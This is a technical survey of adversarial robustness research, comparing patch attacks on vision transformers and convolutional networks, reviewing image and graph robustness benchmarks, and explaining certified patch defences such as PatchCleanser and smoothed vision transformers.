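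Alignment with the token grid matters less when the patch is larger and the attacker trains it for random positions. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small network to generate a single patch intended to cause a chosen misclassification on many images at random positions. Against ViT-B, the attack succeeded 6.7% of the time at 48×48 pixels, 69.6% at 64×64 and 97.1% at 80×80. At any position, patches of these sizes fully cover at least 4, 9 and 16 tokens, respectively.

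Even a large patch can fail when it is shifted. Gu and colleagues optimised 112×112-pixel patches for one position and then moved them. On DeiT-small, the success rate was 34.5% after a 16-pixel shift along one axis and 5.25% after a 4-pixel shift along the same axis, although the patch still fully covered 42 tokens after the smaller shift. Training over many positions therefore seems essential for a sticker that has to work in front of a camera.

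### Letting the attacker choose the position

The gap between 61.5% and 30.6% depends on where the patch is placed. Gu and colleagues found that DeiT is about equally vulnerable everywhere, while a ResNet is most vulnerable near the centre, even when the main object is in a corner. Their success rates appear to be averaged over positions, which lowers the ResNet's rate because attacks on it work poorly at most positions.

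Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched for the best patch position. They spent 20 steps on each of all 196 positions that line up with the token grid and 169 that straddle four tokens, then another 480 steps on the most promising fifth. Robust accuracy on 1,000 images was 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50.

One 16×16 patch in the right place almost completely breaks both models, so the earlier Patch-Fool figures of 6.25% and 24.00% were loose upper bounds on their accuracy under attack. The 13.1% that Lovisotto and colleagues reported for DeiT-B with a patch fixed in the corner was also a loose upper bound. Croce and Hein reduced that accuracy to 0% with a different loss and a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

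Aligned patches raised DeiT-S's loss much more than unaligned ones, but both kinds made it misclassify every image. Unaligned patches were slightly more effective against XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions. XCiT-S had the highest worst-case robust accuracy of the three models, at 4.1%.

Croce and Hein used published weights for the ordinarily trained models, so the training recipes weren't matched. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix might have kept more than 1.2%. Their search is still strong evidence that "twice as vulnerable" describes an average position, not the worst case.

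Adversarial training changes the order again. Croce and Hein ran the same patch attack on Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained models, which are about equally robust to faint changes. DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 14.5%. A ConvNeXt-T trained by Croce and Hein kept 21.9%, so the gap again seems to reflect a weakness of ResNets more than a strength of transformers.

### Why the two studies disagree

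Bai and colleagues concluded that transformers and convolutional networks are about equally robust to patches, while Gu and colleagues concluded that transformers are far less robust. Both conclusions can be right because the two groups tested different things.

Patch size alone explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Bai and colleagues allowed patches over 10% of the image, while Gu and colleagues mostly used 0.5%. But Gu and colleagues also tried larger patches, and DeiT did worse than the convolutional network at every size until both models failed on every image.

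DeiT-S's initial 28-point lead against texture patches came from the training recipe, since augmentation alone removed it. Gu and colleagues also found a gap, but their two models shared a recipe, so that gap must have another cause.

Aligning patches with the transformer's token grid accounts for part of that gap. ResNet-50 has no token grid, so its rate should stay near 30.6% for unaligned patches. If it does, the gap shrinks from 31 points to about 17 without alignment.

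The content of the patch is probably the main remaining difference. In Gu and colleagues' tests, DeiT was more robust to altered pixels that had not been optimised, but less robust to optimised ones. An attack using a dictionary of textures falls between these cases, because the attacker can choose a harmful texture but can't tune each pixel to the weights of the first layer. This explanation fits both results, but it is an inference, because neither team ran both attacks on the same pair of models. Texture Patch Attack also works without gradients, so a weaker search could have had the same effect as the restricted content.

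### Is attention to blame?

Gu and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to attention, which can ignore a damaged token but which an attacker can also direct to an adversarial one. To support this, they measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in each pixel. An adversarial patch the size of one token, covering 0.5% of the image, accounted for 1.98% of the total response in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet-50. The patch had a disproportionate influence on the transformer but was far from dominating the response, and the most influential pixel lay outside it more than 90% of the time. Sensitivity to pixel changes is also only an indirect measure of attention.

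Their proposed defence, smoothed attention, tests the idea more directly. It divides every attention score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

If the attacker's token has a score of 7 and the other 196 tokens, including the class token, have 0, it gets 85% of the attention at a softmax temperature of 1 and 14% at a temperature of 2. Gu and colleagues report that raising the temperature made DeiT more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. An attacker could cancel the effect in this example by raising the score to 14, so the defence relies on high scores being hard to reach.

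Comparisons with other architectures give mixed support. MLP-Mixer splits the image into tokens like a vision transformer but has no attention. One adversarial token fooled it on 31.36% of images, close to ResNet-50's rate. Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, found a similar pattern when they ran Patch-Fool on a randomly chosen token. The smallest Swin kept 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 6.6% for DeiT-S. They used published weights, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

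Shao found the opposite, with a 48×48 patch succeeding 59.5% of the time against Swin-B and 6.7% against ViT-B. This is possibly because Swin starts by dividing the image into squares of 4×4 pixels, so a patch at a random position is never more than two pixels out of alignment with those squares in either direction. Local attention may protect a model against a tiny patch made for one image without protecting it against a larger, universal one.

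None of these comparisons changes attention alone. MLP-Mixer and Swin also differ from DeiT in several other ways. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that comparisons of vision transformers and convolutional networks under attack are still largely empirical and don't analyse what attention does during adversarial training. Attention is a plausible cause of vision transformers' weakness to small optimised patches, but how much it contributes is unknown.

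### Newer encoders

The controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use better models and more careful tuning, but they test faint changes to images or ordinary image damage instead of optimised patches.

The largest matched comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which fine-tuned 40 pre-trained models on six small datasets with two adversarial training losses. It tuned the settings separately for each of 1,440 configurations, whereas earlier benchmarks had used the same settings for all. With full fine-tuning, a convolutional network ranked first on every dataset. ConvNeXt-B was the best overall, followed by two hybrids of convolution and attention.

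The choice of loss affected this ranking. Convolutional and hybrid models did better with TRADES, a loss that also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the clean and altered image. Attention-based models did about equally well with either loss. Each configuration had a fixed amount of computing, so models that take longer to train presumably got fewer tuning attempts. The study tested models only up to 90 million parameters, and its authors acknowledge that attention-based models may do better at larger sizes.

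Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared more closely matched models in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Their CLIP models were similar in size, pre-trained on the same images and captions, and given the same adversarial fine-tuning. They tested the models on identifying which of two pictures looked more like a third. ConvNeXt encoders often did better than vision transformers, although this task may not predict how well a model classifies images under attack.

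Pre-training can change the ranking even when the architecture stays the same. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compared CLIP and DINOv2 using the same large vision transformer. DINOv2 was more stable under JPEG compression, fog and Gaussian noise, but less stable under several other perturbations.

Comparisons across many published models can't easily separate the effects of model size, training data and architecture. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with black-box changes such as geometric masks and image corruptions. Attack success fell by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training data and about 13 for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data (correlation 0.59), so comparing a large new transformer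 with an old ResNet doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

Matched training is still not routine. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four adversarially trained models with the same limit on pixel changes. Its ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, while its ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and an older optimiser. The paper reports this difference, but using its figures to rank the architectures would require retraining the ResNet with the same recipe.

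## Shared benchmarks and large re-evaluations

A shared benchmark makes results easier to compare by testing every model with the same inputs, attacks, budget and scoring. HarmBench does this for jailbreaks, and other teams have built benchmarks for image classifiers and graph neural networks. But a fixed set of attacks may suit some models better than others, and a ranking under one kind of budget may not hold under another. Developers also know the attacks in advance, so a high score may partly mean that a model resists those particular attacks.

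### AutoAttack's four attacks

The usual shared test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks that work without tuning for each model:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. It shortens its steps when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and aims at several wrong classes in turn.
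- FAB looks for the smallest change that gives the image a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack is the random search that repaints squares and needs no gradients.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), guards against one form of hidden gradient. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

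where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. (The targeted version has a slightly different denominator.) If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. A developer could multiply all the scores by 100 without changing any prediction. The model's confidence would then round to 100% and the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but the DLR would still be −0.5.

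An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so each attack needs to run only on the images where the earlier ones failed. In a demonstration on 50 images, a model classified 46 correctly. APGD-CE caused it to misclassify 19 of these, and untargeted APGD-DLR added one more. This left robust accuracy at 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary projected gradient descent.

### RobustBench's rules

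*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank published defences. Because a fixed attack can't adapt to every defence, the benchmark restricts which ones may enter. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, make predictions without randomness, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

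RobustBench's rules don't prevent every overestimate of robustness, so anyone who finds a stronger attack on an entry can submit the result. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, one model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% once someone added attacks transferred from the network it was built on. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A third, MeanSparse, would rank first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls it the most robust model, using the higher figure.

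### Where vision transformers stand

In May 2026, the top three models on the list of downloadable ImageNet models were all versions of Swin-L, a large transformer with local attention. The best had 59.68% robust accuracy when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 4/255. The highest-ranked purely convolutional model, ConvNeXt-L, was fifth with 58.48%.

Those positions make the difference look larger than it is. The table pairs transformers with convolutional networks from the same training study:

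| Study and model size | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023), large | Swin-L, 59.56% | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% |
| Liu and colleagues (2023), base | Swin-B, 56.16% | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82% |
| Singh and colleagues, base | ViT-B, 54.66% | ConvNeXt-B, 56.14% |

With 5,000 test images, gaps of this size could be largely due to chance. Training matters far more, as the four entries that use Swin-B range from 38.30% to 56.16% in robust accuracy.

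The list also leaves out at least one much stronger result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a very large vision transformer that beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points. The best transformer on the CIFAR-10 board, by contrast, ranks only 44th, with 57.58% against 73.71% for the leading convolutional network. Transformers take the first two places on the ImageNet board for ordinary damage such as noise and blur, but this damage is not designed to fool the model.

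Leaderboard entries aren't all independent evidence. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined the top 24 ImageNet entries in February 2025 and found that three were built on the trained weights of two others. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same architectures and found an average gap of 8.5 percentage points.

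### Why the ranking says little about patches

The ImageNet board allows only faint changes to each pixel, so hardly any adversarial patch is in its perturbation set. Croce and Hein tested adversarially trained models against both kinds of change, and against a two-pixel frame around the image:

| Model | Every pixel, 4/255 | One 16×16 patch | Two-pixel frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
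| ResNet-50, modified | 44.0% | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| XCiT-S | 41.7% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.2% | 16.4% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| DeiT-S | 35.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

DeiT-S ranks last in the first column, second in the next and first in the final column. ConvNeXt-T performs best against faint changes and patches but worst against frames. Someone using the leaderboard to choose a model for a camera where stickers might appear in view could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

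Croce and colleagues have no leaderboard for patches. The closest thing to a standard patch test is probably *ImageNet-Patch*, a 2022 dataset by Pintor and colleagues with ten ready-made patches to paste onto photographs. It is quick to run, but because the patches are fixed, it only measures whether they transfer to the model being tested. A model that passes can still be fooled by a patch made specifically for it.

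### A graph benchmark with 453,000 training runs

Ngo and colleagues suspected that published graph attacks owed some of their success to favourable tests, with untuned models, a single data split or easy targets. They re-tested six attacks: Nettack, the fast gradient attack (FGA), projected gradient descent, PR-BCD, GOttack and SGA, which searches only a small subgraph around the target. The seventh attack was a naive baseline of their own. They used six graphs, four undefended models and nine defences. The procedure was:

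1. Split the nodes into training, validation and test sets in five different ways.
2. For each split, train the model with every combination of settings from a fixed list, and keep the one with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph. Tune the attacker's surrogate the same way.
3. Train the chosen model three times, and each time pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
4. Attack each node with budgets of one to five edges. Test the trained model on the altered graph (evasion), then retrain it on that graph and test again (poisoning).

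The large graph had only one split. Of the 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were for tuning, so the total mostly reflects how carefully the team chose the models.

The tuning changed misclassification rates by an average of 5.2 points, and by as much as 19, compared with fixed settings. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on PubMed.

### Choosing the targets

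Many earlier studies chose 40 target nodes as Nettack did, half by the model's confidence and half at random. Well-connected nodes are rare, so this method mostly misses them. Ngo and colleagues instead chose ten nodes from each of five groups: highest degree, lowest degree, most confident, least confident and random.

In poisoning tests on undefended models, the average misclassification rate for high-degree nodes was only 5% to 28%. In evasion tests on Cora with three of the strongest attacks, the average rate was 88% for nodes with one link, 61% for nodes with five and 6% for nodes with 14. Taking degree into account when choosing targets lowered attack success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average and by about 15 points on PubMed.

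They conclude that studies that ignore degree overstate how fragile these models are. That holds for an attacker who can change a fixed number of edges, but part of the effect comes from the fixed budget. Five edges is five times the links of a node with one link, but 5% of the links of a node with 100. Nettack's original budget, the node's degree plus two, allowed more changes on well-connected nodes. Which budget is fairer depends on whether each fake link takes the attacker the same effort to add.

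The new selection is also biased, because the best-connected nodes make up a fifth of the targets but a tiny share of the graph. The overall average therefore doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed on a typical node, and the rates for each group are more useful.

### The naive baseline

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate. It adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one whose features, together with those of its own neighbours, have the largest sum.

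Against undefended models on citation networks, the attack was the weakest of the seven. But in tests on defended models, covering three graphs, three defences and five budgets, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against the GRAND defence, it had the highest rate in 26 of 30 settings. It took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 nodes on Cora with one edge each, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

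Some of these wins are too small to mean much. In evasion tests on Cora with a budget of one edge, all seven attacks on GNNGuard had misclassification rates between 6.3% and 8.4%, and the results for each attack varied by several points between runs. With 50 targets, misclassifying one more node raises the rate by two points. The baseline also isn't the best attack overall, since Nettack had the best average rank over the homophilic graphs (those where linked nodes usually share a class) when the team counted eight of the defences.

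Wherever a half-random method beats the optimised attacks, as it does against GRAND, the optimised attacks have missed more effective changes that were possible within the same budget. They were designed to find edges that fool an ordinary graph network, and those edges may not fool a defended one.

### Graphs with unlike neighbours

Citation networks are homophilic because papers tend to cite others in their field. Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of linked Wikipedia pages, are heterophilic, meaning that linked nodes often belong to different classes. The attacks ranked very differently on the two types of network. On undefended models, Nettack's average rank out of seven fell from 1.64 on the citation networks to 5.48 on the Wikipedia networks, while FGA's improved from 3.10 to 1.92. With one edge changed on Squirrel, Nettack fooled a GCN on 1.9% of targets, FGA on 62.4% and PR-BCD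 on 69.9%.

Ngo and colleagues don't isolate the cause. GOttack, which shares Nettack's surrogate loss, also did badly, at 13.3%. But a linear surrogate can't fully explain the poor results, because SGA also uses one and reached 52.0%. Researchers who tested only on citation networks would have picked nearly the worst attack for Squirrel.

### Few attacks finish on a large graph

The largest graph, OGB-arXiv, has 169,343 nodes. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit, and only on two undefended models. FGA and projected gradient descent ran out of memory. Nettack took about 21 minutes to change one edge for one target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets.

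SGA did best, fooling the GCN on 58.7% of targets in the evasion test with five edges, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 36.7% for the baseline. Geisler and colleagues had reported a 92% success rate for PR-BCD on a graph from the same source, but their attacker had access to the tested model and a budget that grew with the target's degree. A method that can handle a large graph therefore isn't necessarily effective there when it works through a surrogate.

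### Two puzzles about GNNGuard

GNNGuard filters out edges between dissimilar nodes. On Chameleon, it had a misclassification rate of zero under every attack and budget because it deleted all the edges. The attackers could change only edges, so their changes could not affect the model's predictions.

This robustness is perfect but useless, because the model no longer uses the graph. A simple classifier that uses only each node's features would also have scored zero. The misclassification rate does not reveal the loss of accuracy because it covers only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. A model that classifies 30% of nodes correctly and one that classifies 90% correctly have the same rate if the attack changes none of their predictions. Reporting clean accuracy alongside that of a classifier without a graph would distinguish them.

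The same gap makes other results hard to interpret. GRAND's average misclassification rate under one-edge evasion attacks was 19.05% on homophilic graphs and 3.33% on heterophilic ones. Ngo and colleagues conclude in one place that defences work better on heterophilic graphs, but say in another that GRAND "deteriorates sharply" there. A lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded, so these figures alone support the first conclusion. GRAND may well have become a worse classifier on heterophilic graphs, but this rate doesn't measure that.

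The second puzzle is that GNNGuard was the best defence on the three citation networks, where it does use the graph. Its misclassification rate averaged 5.0% for evasion and 5.9% for poisoning with one edge. Mujkanovic and colleagues, however, had found that such defences looked much weaker under adaptive attacks.

Both findings can be true because they describe different attackers. Most of the attacks in the 2026 benchmark were optimised on an undefended surrogate. They tend to link the target to dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard removes those links. As with Jaccard-GCN, an attacker who knows about the filter can choose edges that pass it, or delete links that the model needs. The 5% figure measures how GNNGuard copes with attackers who prepared for a different model. A better-informed attacker could do no more damage than they did, or far more, and the benchmark results can't settle which.

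Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and report only marginal differences from the surrogate version. This is weak evidence that adaptation doesn't matter, because PR-BCD depends on gradients, and a filter that cuts edges below a threshold may make them unreliable. A proper adaptive attack would first have to work around the filter. They exclude such attacks because they assume that neither side knows the other's method. That setting is reasonable to study, but it means the "most effective defence" is the most effective against attackers who don't know about it.

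### The earlier Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, covered different ground:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Whole test set | Chosen nodes |
| Timing | Evasion | Evasion and poisoning |
| Main changes | Edges, or injected nodes | Edges |
| Attacks | 12 | 7, including the baseline |
| Largest graph | 659,574 nodes | 169,343 nodes |
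| Heterophilic graphs | Not separated | Two |

Here the test nodes are new to the model, as new users would be. The attacker knows the graph but not the model or its defence. Zheng and colleagues accept that a defence can't stay completely secret, so they run each attack on many defences. This rewards defences that work against a range of attacks, but it isn't an adaptive test either.

They had also already built their benchmark around node degree. They removed the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, divided the rest into three groups by degree, and sampled test nodes from each. On their largest graph, an injection attack cut an undefended graph attention network's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% on the low-degree group, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on the high-degree group. This result is hard to reconcile with Ngo and colleagues' claim that the resistance of high-degree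 nodes had gone undetected because most tests used small graphs.

The two benchmarks also led to different recommendations for defence. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial training and layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values, beat defences designed for graphs. Ngo and colleagues left out adversarial training because it needs a clean graph, which a victim of poisoning may not have.

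Zheng and colleagues score models on their leaderboard by a weighted average of accuracy across attacks, with the i-th most damaging attack weighted in proportion to 1/i². With six results, including the one without an attack, the most damaging gets about two thirds of the weight. One adversarially trained model had 57.2% accuracy under the strongest attack and a weighted score of 59.8%. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any attack breaks it, so its rule would give this model at most 57.2%. That rule is better for estimating the worst case, while the weighted average suits a defender who expects a mixture of attackers.

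### What to report with a comparison

For two results to be comparable, the researchers have to report:

- the model's size and training data, the settings they tried and the number of data splits;
- how they chose the targets, with separate results for easy and hard ones;
- the budget, for graphs both as a number of edges and relative to the node's degree;
- what the attacker knew, and whether anyone designed an attack for that particular defence;
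- the result of a naive attack with the same budget;
- clean accuracy and, for graphs, the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the edges;
- which runs failed for lack of time or memory.

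## Proofs of robustness within a budget

A certificate proves that no input in the perturbation set changes the model's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) divides a certifiable defence against patches into two procedures. The inference procedure takes an image, attacked or not, and returns an answer. The certification procedure takes a clean test image with its true label and determines how badly the inference procedure could do on that image under any allowed attack. Developers run the certification procedure only when they evaluate a model, since nobody knows the true label of an image in use. A user of a model with 60% certified accuracy therefore can't tell whether the guarantee covers the next image.

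### How two masks defeat any patch

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) works with any image classifier. It hides parts of the image behind square masks, arranged so that at least one mask fully covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) use 9×9 masks, starting every five pixels, to cover a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image. A mask that starts at column 10 covers any patch that starts in columns 10 to 14, and the next mask starts at column 15. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks.

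To certify a clean image, the classifier must get it right under each of the 36 single masks and each of the 630 pairs, or 666 maskings in all. On a new image, PatchCleanser then follows three steps:

1. Classify the image under each single mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If all of these two-mask predictions match the dissenting one, return it.
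3. If no dissenting prediction passes, return the majority label.

Suppose a clean photograph of a dog has a certificate and an attacker adds a patch. One mask, M, covers the patch completely, so the attacked photograph under M is identical to the clean photograph under M. The classifier therefore predicts "dog" under M, with or without any second mask. If all the predictions in step 1 agree, they must agree on "dog".

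If "dog" is in the minority, M passes step 2 and PatchCleanser returns "dog". A dissenting mask that gives "cat" fails step 2, because adding M covers the patch and changes the prediction back to "dog". If "dog" is in the majority, every dissenter fails for the same reason and step 3 returns "dog". The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it also holds for attacks not yet invented.

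### When a mask hides the answer

The proof requires a classifier that can recognise the object with two parts of the image missing. Saxena and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers can rarely do this with German traffic signs. A small convolutional network had an error rate of about 3% with a mask at the border and 50–59% with a mask over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs got a certificate, because 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without their digits.

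They then trained the classifiers on images hidden behind random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. The patch covers 2.4% of the image, and all the figures below include the defence:

| Classifier and training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
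| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the figures in the last two columns. For the mask-aware ResNet-50 on these 2,000 test images, that range is 60.0% to 85.7%. The upper bound is loose because Saxena and colleagues optimised their patches against the undefended classifier and placed them at random positions. For the normally trained ResNet-50, the range is 4.8% to 74.6%, so a low certified accuracy doesn't prove that a model is easy to break.

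Photographs with several objects are also hard to certify. Jacob and colleagues apply PatchCleanser separately to each possible object to decide whether it is present. On MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes, average precision was 85.3% on clean images, but certified average precision was 44.9%.

### Recovery and detection

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, meaning it returns the right label despite a patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. The system has to raise an alarm if a patch makes the model wrong, but it doesn't have to find the right label.

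Single masks are enough for detection. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under all 36 of them. If a patch then changes the label of the unmasked image, the classifier still gives the right label under the mask that covers the patch. The two labels disagree, so the detector warns the user. An image that passes all 666 checks for recovery also passes these 36, so with the same classifier and masks, the detection percentage is never lower than the recovery percentage.

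*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) is a detector of this kind for vision transformers. It hides a region by stopping the other image tokens from attending to it, rather than by blacking out pixels. It needs no extra training, so clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 81.8%, and it certified 67.1% of images against patches covering 2% of the image area.

That 67.1% is a detection figure and shouldn't be ranked against a recovery figure. A driver can take over when a detector raises an alarm, but an unsupervised robot may need the right label. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system could also set off the alarm on purpose.

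### Voting over partly visible images

Smoothing is another way to achieve certified recovery. Levine and Feizi's 2020 version for patches hides nearly all of the image and has the classifier label what is left. It repeats this many times with different parts visible and outputs the most common label. Because a patch is small, it appears in only some of the views and can change only the labels for those views.

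Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, mostly show the classifier a column 19 pixels wide. A 224-pixel-wide image gives 224 such columns, since a column may wrap around the edge. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most Δ = m + b − 1 columns of width b, which is 50 for a 32-pixel patch. The winning class c has a certificate if

$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

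where n counts the votes. The factor of two is there because each corrupted vote can leave the winner and go to a rival. With 160 votes against 50, the worst outcome is 110 against 100, so the winner is safe. With 150 against 60, the attacker could make it 100 against 110.

Vision transformers suit this method because they treat an image as a set of tokens and can simply drop the hidden ones. A 19-pixel column usually overlaps only 28 of the 196 tokens. A convolutional network has to process the blank area as well. Results on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, were:

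| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

The transformers score 10 to 13 points higher than convolutional networks of similar size. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that transformers are more robust than ResNets to ordinary damage to their tokens, though more vulnerable to an optimised patch. Smoothing uses the transformers' robustness to ordinary damage to protect them against optimised patches.

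Clean accuracy is still well below the 81.8% of an undefended ViT-B, which also processes the same images in only 0.95 seconds. Salman and colleagues cut the defense's processing time from 31.5 seconds to 3.2 by moving the column ten pixels at a time, and certified accuracy fell only to 36.9%.

Voting works badly when the object is small, because most columns show only background. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images and padded them back to full size. The margin between the top two classes narrowed, and certified accuracy dropped sharply once the images were shrunk from 32 pixels to 20.

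### A certificate that isn't one

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to recover the correct label with a single round of masks. The masks overlap so that six of them cover any given patch. When the predictions disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times, if there is one, and otherwise the majority label. For a vision transformer on ImageNet with 2% patches, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% "certified robust accuracy", compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

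CertMask's 75.5% isn't certified recovery, because none of the paper's four theorems proves that the returned label stays correct. They concern when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed. The rule can fail if the model predicts the right label under the six masks that cover the patch and also under a seventh that covers nearly all of it. The right label then appears seven times instead of six, so CertMask returns the majority label, which may be the attacker's.

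Near misses of this kind should be common because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for these settings. That is more than PatchCleanser's 666 maskings, although the paper presents a single round as requiring less computation. If 75.5% is the share of clean images that the classifier gets right under every mask, it would support a claim about detection, and PatchCensor would be the fairer comparison.

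### Real attacks on certified detectors

In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (December 2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues ran patch attacks on certified detectors and compared the results with the certificates. One detector applied the single-mask rule to a transformer pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images. It certified 69.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, close to a corrected figure of 69.4% for PatchCensor.

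A defence succeeded on an image if it caught every harmful version the attack produced. For each detector, the success rate was higher than the certified share, as the proofs require. The gap depended on the dataset. With 2% patches, the attack succeeded on almost every uncertified ImageNet image, so the certified share was close to the true robustness. On German traffic signs, it succeeded on only somewhat more than a quarter of the uncertified images.

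The HiCert detector also certifies some images that fail the single-mask rule. Suppose one mask makes the classifier read a "50" sign as "100" with 60% confidence. An attacker could put a patch under that mask and make the classifier read "100" in every other view too, leaving no disagreement. But the mask hides the patch, so the classifier's confidence in that view stays at 60%. HiCert catches the attack because it warns whenever a masked prediction agrees with the overall answer but has confidence below a threshold, such as 80%.

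In one comparison on ImageNet, HiCert succeeded on 94% of images and the single-mask rule on 67.2%. The 67.2% must be for patches larger than 2%, since the rule certifies more images than that with 2% patches. With the 80% threshold, HiCert's certified accuracy for 2% patches was 82.0%, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 82.5%.

These gains come with many false alarms. HiCert warned on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier got right, compared with 16.0% for the single-mask rule. A threshold of 90% raised certified accuracy to 82.4% and false alarms to 83.4%. Because a detector that always warned would certify everything, a more useful measure is the share of clean images that are correctly classified, certified and free of an alarm. By that measure, HiCert falls from 69.3% to 42.4%. Zhou and colleagues accept this trade-off for safety-critical systems, but it would be hard to accept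 in a car that hands control to the driver at every alarm.

### When the image may already contain a patch

A PatchCleanser user could run the certification check on an incoming image, using the classifier's answer in place of the unknown true label. But if a patch has changed that answer, the image can never pass the check, because the classifier gives a different answer when a mask covers the patch. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the user gets no certificate when one would matter most.

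*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this with up to four masks. If an image seems to contain a patch, MRCert looks for a first mask with which the label stays the same whichever three more masks it adds. The first mask covers the existing patch, and the others show that another patch would not change the label. The certificate then applies to every image that differs from the input by at most one patch, including the original clean image.

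In one test, 500 ImageNet images were attacked with a patch. Among the images on which the patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% when the patch was 16×16 pixels and 24.8% when it was 32×32. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. MRCert does worse than PatchCURE in the usual test on clean images, with a certified accuracy of 39.5% against a 32×32 patch, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

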